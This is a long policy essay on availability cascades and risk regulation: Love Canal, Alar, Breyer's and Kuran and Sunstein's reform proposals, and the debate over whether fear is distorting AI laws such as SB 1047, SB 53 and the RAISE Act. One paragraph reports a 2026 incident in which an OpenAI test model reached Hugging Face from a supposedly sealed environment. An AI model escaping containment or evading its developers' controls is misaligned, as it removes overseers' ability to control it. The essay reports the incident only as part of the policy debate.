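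The health evidence is mixed but shows no sign of mass poisoning. Gensburg and colleagues traced about 6,000 former residents and counted 725 deaths from 1979 to 1996. That was 4% more than expected from death rates in the rest of the state, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heart attack deaths were 39% above the state rate but no higher than in the surrounding county. Deaths from accidents, suicide and other injuries were 41% above the state rate. The researchers couldn't tell whether the landfill contributed to this higher rate, though they thought chemicals or stress might have.

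In *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009), the same team found slightly fewer cancers than expected. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40% above the state rate, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. The team also criticized the alarming chromosome study, which had no control group, and noted that a better-designed study had found no excess of abnormalities. The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011), which found a statistically significant increase in premature births at Love Canal before the relocation.

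Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* treats the state's research as vindication for the skeptics, because residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects. The premature births complicate that reading. Scott's (2008) *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* reports that Gibbs accused health officials of a "final whitewash."

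Other reasons for caution are less conspiratorial. Clapp (2009) points out in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that nobody could measure the residents' exposure before 1978 and that many were still fairly young when the follow-up ended. The state health department conceded that it might be unable to link any unusual illness to the chemicals (Sun Journal, 2004). Most of the death and cancer records date from after the evacuation, so they can't show what would have happened if everyone had stayed. Kuran and Sunstein were probably right that the public overestimated the danger, but that doesn't mean the families nearest the canal should have remained there.

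### Alar

Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apple trees to keep the fruit from dropping early. Heating turns some of it into UDMH, which causes tumors in laboratory animals. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), estimated that Alar would give cancer to between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, or about 1 in 4,200 of those exposed. Kuran and Sunstein write that the NRDC predicted these cancers by age six, but according to HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, the group meant that the children would develop cancer eventually. NRDC's *All About Alar* explains that the group focused on children because they are smaller than adults, often eat more fruit and are probably more sensitive to toxic chemicals.

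CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast the story to about 40 million people, against a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. NRDC had planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that shoppers couldn't avoid it. Meryl Streep joined the campaign, schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the federal government set aside $15 million to buy surplus apples. Uniroyal, which made Alar, stopped selling it for use on food.

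The EPA put the risk at 1 in 111,000 and later at 1 in 250,000. If all 22 million American preschoolers had been exposed, the later figure would mean about 90 cancers, compared with more than 5,000 at NRDC's rate. Kuran and Sunstein doubt that withdrawing Alar would have passed a cost-benefit test, because more expensive apples could lead people to eat less fruit.

They also write that the EPA joined the "alarmist bandwagon," which is unfair to the agency. The American Council on Science and Health, a group that dismisses the danger, acknowledges in a 2009 publication that the EPA had announced plans for a special review of Alar in 1980. In its press release *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989), the agency based its decision to end the chemical's use on food partly on new evidence of tumors in mice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Alar Panic Shows Power of Media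 to Trigger Fear* (1994), the agency's acting head said on *60 Minutes* that Alar should come off the market. But the newspaper also reports that the EPA had considered the earlier tests too weak to justify an immediate ban, so the publicity may well have sped up the agency's decision.

Experts continued to disagree. In 1991 the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop said that Alar had never endangered anyone when growers used it properly, but a year later the EPA repeated that long-term exposure posed an unacceptable risk. In *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* (1996), the journalist Elliott Negin admits that viewers overreacted by mistaking a long-term threat for an immediate one, but argues that Alar's risks far outweighed its benefits. He also cites the apple growers' failed $250 million lawsuit against *60 Minutes*, although the courts found only that the growers couldn't prove the broadcast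 false.

Much of this dispute is about whether Alar can cause cancer, but it is more useful to ask how often it would do so at the amounts people ate. A very small risk may still justify a ban if the chemical isn't worth much, because the ban then breaks even at a low probability of harm. That would be a good argument for withdrawing Alar, but it wouldn't justify the panic. Kuran and Sunstein can reasonably reply that there were cheaper ways to get growers to switch to something else.

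A cascade may also have contributed to the belief that Alar was harmless. Negin found about 80 articles from 1995 and 1996 that took a position on whether Alar had posed a risk, and all but a handful called the scare a false alarm. He attributes this to a public relations campaign by the food and chemical industries. The American Council on Science and Health, which he says received money from Uniroyal, later published an article congratulating itself on helping to spread the message.

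### Useful cascades and true beliefs

Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can serve any side. Businesses publicize enormous jury awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. Environmental groups used the Exxon Valdez oil spill to demand stricter rules, and oil and shipping companies accused them of raising false alarms.

Cascades can also do good. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a case in which global warming is a serious problem but anyone who says so is treated as a fanatic. The same social pressure that can spread an alarm would then keep privately worried people silent, and each would underestimate how many others agreed. A campaign that made the danger vivid could end the silence and overcome public apathy.

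Kuran and Sunstein joke that they are exploiting their readers' own availability heuristic by opening with vivid stories. They insist that the theory doesn't depend on these examples, so a reader who thinks the evidence justified the response to Love Canal can still accept it. That is a fair defense of the mechanism they describe. But they also call cascades a major, perhaps the leading, source of the scares that distort federal regulation, and they use this claim to argue for protecting officials from public pressure. Three cases picked to illustrate the theory can't show how common harmful cascades are, especially when people still dispute two of them.

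The theory explains why a belief spreads, but the belief could still be true. In the waste dump example, four cascades out of five were correct, and residents in a mistaken cascade would behave just like residents in a correct one. The number of people who hold a belief is still weaker evidence for it if the belief spread through a cascade, since 500 residents may be repeating the evidence of two. That weakens the case for the belief, but to show that the belief is false, a critic needs evidence about the danger itself, such as the records of deaths and cancers from Love Canal.

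## The proposal to insulate regulators from public fear, and its critics

Weighing evidence like the Love Canal health records is work for specialists, and Stephen Breyer thought that American politics often kept them from doing it well. *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) proposes giving an elite group of civil servants much more control over the regulation of small risks. Kuran and Sunstein proposed further reforms in 1999. Critics of these proposals deny that regulators were doing as badly as Breyer believed and doubt that experts can keep their own values out of such decisions.

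### Three faults and a vicious circle

Breyer found three faults in how agencies regulate risk. One is tunnel vision, in which an agency pursues its goal so zealously that it loses sight of the cost. Zubler's (1994) review, also called *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, retells Breyer's example of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. An extra $9.3 million of cleanup there raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat the dirt from 70 to 245. No children ate dirt at the swampy site, and everyone involved agreed that more than half of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000 anyway.

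The last part of a risk is often the most expensive to remove. Christopher DeMuth, a Reagan administration official, described regulators who eliminate 95% of a risk when eliminating 90% would cost half as much. In his example, the final 5 percentage points cost as much as the first 90 combined, so each of those final points is 18 times as expensive.

Breyer called the second fault random agenda selection, because agencies often choose which dangers to take up based on publicity. He cited a 1990 study for the EPA, which found that the public worried about industrial pollution of waterways and hardly at all about radon, while experts ranked the two in reverse. Sunstein reports that the agency's experts rated none of the public's main health worries highly, including radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites. The EPA noted with concern that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's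 priorities.

The third fault is inconsistency. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule on hazardous waste disposal cost $4.2 billion, or 42,000 times as much. Agencies also overlooked dangers their own rules created. Some sewage rules would have saved one life every five years, but they encouraged people to burn the waste, which would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for every life saved.

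Breyer blamed this on a vicious circle. People misjudge small risks and become alarmed. Congress responds with strict laws, which are often inconsistent because it can't work out detailed scientific standards itself. Agencies then have to estimate dangers they can't measure directly, since no one can deliberately expose people to a chemical for decades. They extrapolate from animal studies and short-term tests using assumptions they can't prove, and the results look arbitrary. Interest groups can then plausibly claim that the rules are too weak, which alarms people further and puts more pressure on Congress. Breyer saw little hope of breaking the circle by educating the public, because he thought the human mind was badly suited to such problems.

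### Breyer's expert group

Breyer wanted to create a prestigious career path in which civil servants would gain experience at several agencies. Some of them would then form a small central group to coordinate risk regulation. His model was the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, but his group would have more authority, staff and scientific expertise. It could also move resources from small problems to large ones. He hoped people would come to trust it for its competence, as Americans trusted the military even while losing faith in other institutions.

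At Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called Breyer's approach "presumptuous and elitist." In a passage Sunstein quotes at length, Biden said Americans have no doubt that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do, but they fear reactors more. He said they also know that moving money from intensive care for the elderly to children's health would save more lives, and they choose not to do it. If he was right, these priorities don't come from ignorance, and better information wouldn't change them.

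Breyer answered the charge that his group would be undemocratic by arguing that it would replace many separate decisions with a few policy choices and publish its reasons, so Congress and the public could see more easily what the government was doing. Zubler accepts this and calls Breyer's economics unassailable, but he worries that experts will underestimate ordinary people. Breyer had written that someone reading a drug label just wants instructions, not a warning about probabilities. Zubler replies that people have different goals and attitudes to risk, so no single instruction suits everyone. He also cites evidence that workers have a fairly accurate idea of the dangers of their jobs.

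### Cost-benefit tests, peer review and a public database

Kuran and Sunstein liked the idea of a group like Breyer's but were more willing to let voters depart from expert rankings. They accepted that people can legitimately object more to one danger than to another equally likely to kill them. Their main aim was to stop governments from rushing to act on false information.

Kuran and Sunstein proposed a committee in Congress that would compare risks and have authority over both laws and spending. When the news was full of waste dumps, for example, the committee could point out how much good the same money would do against asthma or cancer. Agencies would also have to carry out cost-benefit analyses, which wouldn't settle every decision but would make it harder to adopt measures that do little good. One such analysis helped defeat a proposal to make young children fly in their own safety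 seats, because it found that the rule would increase deaths by leading more families to drive. The method can also favor regulation, and Kuran and Sunstein say it amply justified phasing out lead in gasoline.

Under peer review, outside scientists would check the evidence for a proposed rule. Kuran and Sunstein think that prompt, well-publicized reviews might have contained the scares over Love Canal and Alar. They recognize that scientists may also be afraid to contradict a popular alarm, so they suggest keeping the reviewers' names secret.

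They also wanted a website, preferably run by an independent organization, that would give a probability or range of probabilities for each risk. Where scientists disagreed, it would present the arguments on both sides. It would publish anonymous opinion surveys beside non-anonymous ones, so that readers could see whether people were hiding their real views.

Kuran and Sunstein wanted a stronger OIRA to check alarming studies and ensure that large dangers received attention and small ones didn't consume huge resources. Morrall (2013), in *Reinvigorating, Strengthening, and Extending OIRA's Powers*, told Congress that the office had reviewed 21,741 of the 129,481 final rules that federal agencies published between 1981 and 2008, about one in six. Sunstein ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012.

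Courts can provide another check by asking whether a rule would plausibly do more good than harm. In 1980 the Supreme Court required the federal workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating a toxic substance. In 1991 an appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on asbestos products, partly because of its cost. Sunstein suggests that an agency may be breaking the law if it neglects probability.

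More controversially, Kuran and Sunstein defend laws that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. They admit that the threat of a lawsuit might also silence people who know about real dangers.

### The dispute over the cost tables

The case for these reforms depends partly on how badly regulators were doing without them. Comparisons like Breyer's became a standard argument after 1986, when Morrall's *A Review of the Record* ranked 44 health and safety rules by cost per life saved. Morrall, then an economist at OIRA, mostly used the agencies' own estimates, but he lowered some of the benefits where he thought they were exaggerated. He compared the costs with estimates from 16 studies of what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risks, which ranged from $400,000 to $9.7 million per life. By that standard, about half of the 26 final rules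 were worth their cost, while ten cost at least $19 million per life.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, attacked the table in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). Donohue disagrees with much of her article in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999), but credits her with several legitimate criticisms. She pointed out that agencies had withdrawn or never adopted some of the worst rules because the costs far exceeded the benefits. She also noted that Morrall's estimates were consistently less favorable than the agencies' and not always well documented. By Donohue's account, these corrections reduced the number of rules that failed the test from 22 to 11.

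Morrall's own figures support the point about unadopted rules. The median cost per life saved was $289 million for the eight rules that agencies had rejected and $2 million for the final ones, so agencies were already screening out some very bad ideas. Morrall marked which rules were final, but anyone who cites all 44 as examples of what regulation costs is misusing the table.

Heinzerling then cut the number of failing rules from 11 to two by removing Morrall's discount rate. Discounting reduces the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At Morrall's rate of 10%, a death averted 20 years from now counts as 1/1.1^20, or about 0.15, of a death averted today. A rule that costs $2 million now for each death averted 20 years from now therefore appears to cost about $13.5 million per life, compared with $3.6 million at a rate of 3%. The choice of rate matters most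 for rules against cancer, which often takes decades to develop.

Morrall argued that discounting costs but not lives leads to absurd results. A rule that saves 100 lives ten years from now would be better than an equally expensive rule that saves 99 lives today. Viscusi (2007), in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, also argues that failing to discount creates inconsistencies, but considers the government's later discount rates more reasonable than its earlier ones. Donohue thinks Heinzerling should have argued for a rate between zero and 10%. That seems right, and between two and 11 of the 44 rules would then fail the test. Even the higher number is much less alarming than Morrall's, although, as Donohue says, a system in which a quarter of the rules fail hardly deserves strong praise.

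Kuran and Sunstein relied on a more dramatic estimate from Tammy Tengs and John Graham's study of 185 life-saving measures. The study estimated that the United States could save 60,000 more lives a year without spending more, or save as many lives as it already did for $31 billion less. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling 2002) found that only 11 of the study's 90 environmental measures had ever taken effect. The EPA had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79, and a court had overturned 21 of them. Tengs said the study had treated only 20 of its 185 measures as completely unused. It must therefore have assumed that someone was paying for at least 59 environmental measures that no agency required.

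This matters because the study's estimate of lives saved depends on moving money from expensive measures to cheaper ones, which is possible only if the money is already being spent. Tengs replied that, according to experts she had consulted, some companies might have adopted the measures without being legally required to. Heinzerling finds it hard to believe that profit-seeking companies would volunteer for such expensive controls, and Tengs offered little evidence that they had.

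There may still be many cheap ways to save lives that the country doesn't use. More than half of the potential gain in the study was in medicine, and less than 2% could come from moving money between EPA programs. The study is therefore poor evidence that an exaggerated fear of chemicals was causing 60,000 deaths a year. Graham nevertheless called the country's priorities "statistical murder."

Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, asks what it means to say that regulatory priorities are wrong. Unequal costs per life saved suggest waste, but canceling an expensive rule won't necessarily save lives elsewhere. If the EPA stopped requiring a factory to install filters, the money would go to the factory's owners or customers rather than to a vaccination program. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement*, grant that regulators are sometimes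 obtuse and stubborn, but they argue that the best-known studies don't show this happening often enough to justify large reforms.

### How many alarms were false

Another way to test the critique is to count how often governments acted against dangers that didn't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature, interviewed experts on regulation, and found 88 alleged examples.

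Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the team counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken mandatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence," defined as 67% or more, that the suspected risk wasn't real. The team looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and then for journal articles.

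Only four cases passed: a 1976 program to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu, warning labels on saccharin, delays in allowing food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn because officials wrongly expected a crop disease to return. About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. Most of the rest were either alarms that never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, or cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers.

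This is a good reason to distrust long lists of supposed scares, but Breyer mostly complained about spending too much on small risks. The New Hampshire dump contained real chemicals, so under Hansen and Tickner's test its cleanup wouldn't count as a false alarm, however wasteful it was. Uncertain cases don't count either. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their test can't show how often governments overreact.

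The swine flu program counts against the hope that experts will prevent overreaction, because experts recommended it. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly strain of 1918, and one died. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following, and according to one theory, epidemics came every eleven years. Health officials weren't giving in to public panic, and even tried to keep the press from spreading gloom. Most members of the government's vaccine committee wanted to vaccinate the population as soon as possible. One suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the minutes record no real discussion of this. The government committed $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the program led to some deaths.

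Yet the decision may have been reasonable at the time. The flu epidemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the program was worth its cost as long as the chance of an epidemic was at least about 7%, ignoring side effects. Most precautions against unlikely disasters turn out to have been unnecessary because the disasters don't happen, so counting false alarms afterward can't show that a government was too cautious.

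### Values, culture and "rival rationality"

Biden's remark about nuclear reactors suggests that an expert who counts only deaths leaves out other things that matter to people, such as whether they chose the risk. This objection would apply even if the cost tables were perfect, and Slovic's defense of a "rival rationality" rests on it too.

Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes have good reason to care about values that experts disregard, but he denies that this excuses neglect of probability. Someone who treats a 1% chance of harm almost like a 99% chance is thinking less clearly than an expert would, not expressing a value. Sunstein makes a similar point about Slovic's work on "intuitive toxicology," which surveyed toxicologists and members of the public about claims such as "man-made chemicals are usually more harmful than natural ones." These are claims about facts, and he thinks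 many of the public's beliefs about them are scientifically implausible.

In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's work on fear, Dan Kahan, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil argued that facts and values are much harder to separate than Sunstein assumed. People's values influence which factual claims they believe. Someone who dislikes inequality and distrusts industry tends to believe that pollution is dangerous, while someone who prizes free enterprise tends to doubt it. Experts have cultural commitments too, so letting them decide might replace the public's values with their own.

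Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural influence is one source of people's mistakes about risk, because people pick up beliefs from those around them and their moral commitments bias their judgment of the facts. He argued that governments should respect citizens' values but needn't defer to the factual errors those values produce.

His reply is convincing when good evidence is available. If health records show that a dump isn't causing cancer, the neighbors' values can't change that. But when experts disagree and no data can settle the question, nobody can say whose beliefs are wrong. An official who simply trusts one group of experts may adopt that group's values without realizing it.

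### Remedies for dangers with unknown odds

Several of the proposed reforms work only if someone can estimate probabilities. Without at least a rough idea of how likely risks are, a committee can't rank them, and Breyer's group couldn't tell which problems were small enough to take money from. Calculating cost per life saved also requires estimating how many people would otherwise die. For a catastrophe without precedent, such as human extinction caused by AI, these estimates would have to be experts' guesses. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein cite research that poses a serious problem for a proposal to give experts more power. It shows that when events are especially hard to predict, experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than lay people who understand how little they know.

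Other reforms could help even if nobody knows the odds. Peer reviewers can notice that a study lacks a control group, as the Love Canal chromosome study did. A public website can report a wide range of estimates and explain why scientists disagree. Anonymous surveys can reveal whether people are exaggerating their fears or hiding them. A cost-benefit analysis can at least list what a rule would cost and what new dangers it might create, and calculate the rule's breakeven probability.

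Slowing down legislation also gives people time to correct mistakes, but it can be harmful if the danger is real. The health officials of 1976 had in mind the recent example of 1957, when the flu arrived earlier than expected and people had received only about a quarter of the vaccine doses by the time massive outbreaks began.

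## The case that fear is distorting AI regulation

Critics explain AI regulation much as Kuran and Sunstein explained the Superfund law. A frightening story spreads, officials feel they have to act, and the country ends up with rules that do more harm than good. No single critic makes the whole case, and they disagree about what governments should do instead. In its strongest form, the combined argument runs:

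1. Stories in which AI wipes out humanity are vivid and frightening.
2. The probability of such a disaster is low, or at least nobody has good evidence that it is high.
3. The alarm spreads mainly because people repeat it and fear for their reputations if they doubt it, not because the evidence is growing stronger.
4. Officials respond to the alarm by restricting AI.
5. The restrictions cost more than they save.

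A rule is a mistake if it does more harm than good, whether the legislators who passed it were calm or panicked. Critics can still use the claims about fear to explain why intelligent officials might adopt a bad rule, and to give voters a reason to be suspicious of a new one before anyone has measured its effects.

### Frightening stories and doubtful numbers

Adam Thierer, now a policy analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, wrote about panics over technology long before ChatGPT, in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. He also borrows the idea of threat inflation from foreign policy research, meaning that elites stir up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. His examples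 include violent video games and warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor."

Thierer breaks an appeal to fear into three steps: a certain outcome is frightening, a certain action will bring it about, and so nobody should take that action. He treats such arguments as fallacies, but the reasoning is sound whenever the action really is likely to cause the outcome, as with a warning label on a bottle of poison. His better objections are that the supposed cause may not produce the harm and that, even if it does, there may be gentler solutions than regulation.

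*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* applies this analysis to AI. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley trace the spread of extinction stories from British tabloids to the June 2023 cover of *Time*, headlined "The End of Humanity". They quote two analysts who describe such coverage as a game of one-upmanship that rewards the most outlandish claims. They accept that AI can pose real threats, but complain that extinction gets most of the attention while the media play down other risks.

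Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay published by his firm, a16z. He argues that AI is math and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks what evidence could show that the fear is wrong.

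The toaster comparison is weak. A chess program isn't alive, but it works effectively toward checkmate, and a system that worked as effectively toward a harmful objective would be dangerous whether or not it wanted anything. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is more reasonable, since nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting to see. But people can test narrower claims, such as whether AI models can evade their developers' controls, and some recent evidence suggests they can.

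That evidence includes an incident in 2026, when a model that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and AI models. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) gives a less alarming account in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Mitchell blames OpenAI's poor security. She may well be right, but careless security is also something a safety law might be written to prevent.

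Ball mainly objects to an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Ball writes that this figure seems "plucked out of thin air" and that few journalists asked where it came from. Andreessen thinks the probability is close to zero, whereas Ball claims only that this estimate has no visible support. An unsupported estimate can be too low as well as too high, so Ball's objection alone doesn't establish that restrictions on AI do more harm than they prevent.

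### How the alarm spreads

Andreessen describes the fear of AI as a moral panic, a social contagion that he thinks has accompanied every important technology since electric lighting. He divides the people behind it into "Baptists" and "bootleggers." During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal liquor. The AI Baptists sincerely believe that AI will kill everyone. The bootleggers are companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors, along with researchers and activists whose salaries depend on the alarm. Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win, and he cites the 2010 banking reform, which was supposed to break up the largest American banks but left them larger.

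Bootleggers resemble availability entrepreneurs, but Kuran and Sunstein thought many availability entrepreneurs were sincere, and Ball thinks Hubinger is sincere too. Andreessen's motives are also open to suspicion, since he could lose money if governments restrict the companies he invests in. Neither side's financial interests are evidence of how dangerous AI is.

The alarm of September 2026 seems to fit the critics' account. According to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, it began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger supported him with his own estimate, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that it was "not unreasonable." Ball finds the reaction odd because the warnings weren't new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published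 a well-known book on the subject in 2014. If old claims suddenly cause widespread alarm, people may be reacting to each other more than to evidence, although a later section considers how well the cascade model explains this episode.

Ball also reports an example of the reputational pressure that Kuran and Sunstein describe. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC that when experts give such warnings, only a "moron" would refuse to listen. But people who worry about AI risk face reputational pressure too. Andreessen calls their concern a cult and a conspiracy theory, which is unlikely to encourage a worried engineer to speak up.

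In *Availability Cascades*, an essay that doesn't discuss AI, Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's theory the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. He warns that the presence or size of a cascade doesn't show how important its subject is. By his own reasoning, the spread of alarm about AI can't show that the danger is small.

### Whether officials give in to the alarm

Politicians did respond in September 2026. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on kill switches, compulsory independent checks and auditors stationed inside AI companies (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Three days later, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Governor Kathy Hochul had said New York could also require a kill switch. Kill switches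 had little support earlier that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included one.

The critics would predict the sudden return of the kill switch, but the governors were also responding to an actual event. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's existing law didn't cover the OpenAI incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. Officials who try to fill a newly discovered gap in a law aren't necessarily panicking.

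Earlier events fit the critics' account less well. In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The magazine New Humanist reported in its Winter 2025 issue that four in five Americans supported the bill, but that intense lobbying by industry groups and companies such as OpenAI helped defeat it. CSIS found a similar pattern across the United States, where the heaviest proposals failed and lighter ones became law. If public alarm controlled AI policy, the opposite should have happened. The lobbying also counts against Andreessen's theory, because a company hoping to profit from regulation has little reason to fight it, though some companies, including Anthropic, do favor more regulation.

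### What an overreaction can cost

Critics often support their case with a list of earlier false alarms. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. In 1964 a magazine declared that the world had entered an age of famine, and in the early 1970s writers said the planet couldn't sustain 4 billion people, though it now has 8 billion. Such lists are weak evidence because whoever compiles them chooses the cases. Hansen and Tickner's team could confirm very few of the alleged false alarms they checked. A forecast of famine can also fail because people act on it, and farmers avoided some of the predicted famines by planting more productive crops.

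The stronger historical argument is that governments can do harm when they act on fear. After the meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and replaced their output with fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more heavily on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people there used less electricity in response, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. At the same rate, the figure for the whole country would be about 4,600. They concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had killed more people than the accident.

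This is a good example for the critics because the harm from the precaution was hard to see. Television viewers around the world watched the plant explode, but nobody could identify the elderly people who would have survived the winter with cheaper heating. Restrictions on AI might also have invisible victims, such as patients who die because a drug arrives five years late.

However, the comparison counts only the deaths the accident caused, not those the shutdown may have prevented. Japan had just learned that an earthquake and tsunami could overwhelm a nuclear plant's defenses, and a second accident might have been far worse. To know whether the shutdown was a mistake, we would need to estimate how likely such an accident was. The study does show that a precaution can kill people, and that officials need to count those deaths.

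Critics worry that AI regulation could reduce freedom as well as innovation. In congressional testimony, Thierer warned that overzealous European rules and excessive state mandates would squeeze American developers. Elsewhere he argues that in guarding against the hypothetical danger of powerful AI, policymakers risk creating a real one, authoritarian control over computing (Thierer, in *Articles by Adam Thierer*). New Humanist takes the danger of AI more seriously but shares some of this concern. It notes that even a 2024 report in favor of monitoring the world's computing power admitted that this could entrench authoritarian regimes. It also warns that laws tend to outlast the panics that produce them, so it recommends expiry dates, judicial review and public debate.

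### What the critics would do instead

A rule may be better than doing nothing but worse than some alternative, and critics have proposed several. In his 2013 article, Thierer favors resilience, in which societies let new technologies develop and learn to cope with problems as they appear. This suits the dangers he was discussing, such as threats to children's safety online, because people can correct their mistakes, but it doesn't suit extinction, since no one would survive to learn from it.

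Lind would rely mainly on existing law, with some modifications. He objects to treating AI as one technology because he sees it as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defense. To support relying on existing law, he cites President Trump and Lina Khan, who headed the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Both had recently argued that the authorities can already prosecute companies for the harm they do. The prospect of prosecution should make companies more careful, but it deters them less when the damage from a disaster could exceed everything they own, and not at all when the disaster would destroy the courts too. Covid, which Lind uses as a comparison, killed millions of people, so it can be an example of governments overreacting to a danger, but not of an imaginary danger.

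Ball, by contrast, wants urgent legislation against fraud, deepfakes, copyright violations and AI-generated child pornography. He worries that talk of extinction, whether intentionally or not, distracts from those problems. His criticism is about priorities, and he would probably think a government that did nothing about AI had been distracted too.

### What the rules and proposals require

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for safety, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut the models down promptly. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome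 at the time. Newsom, however, objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He didn't accuse the bill's supporters of exaggerating the danger.

A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All developers of models above the 10^26 threshold must publish a basic report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the relevant authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also bars them from making materially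 false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents. Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened a registration portal for large developers in November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, those fines would be 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. The state attorney general has created a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 and also requires outside evaluations.

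The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Estimates cited by CSIS put three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above only the European one. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin fining developers who break them. A voluntary code of practice specifies how to meet these duties, including through outside evaluations in many cases. The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, a stronger power than SB 53 gives California.

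The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order in June 2026 set up a framework in which companies can choose to give the government access to their models before release. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too.

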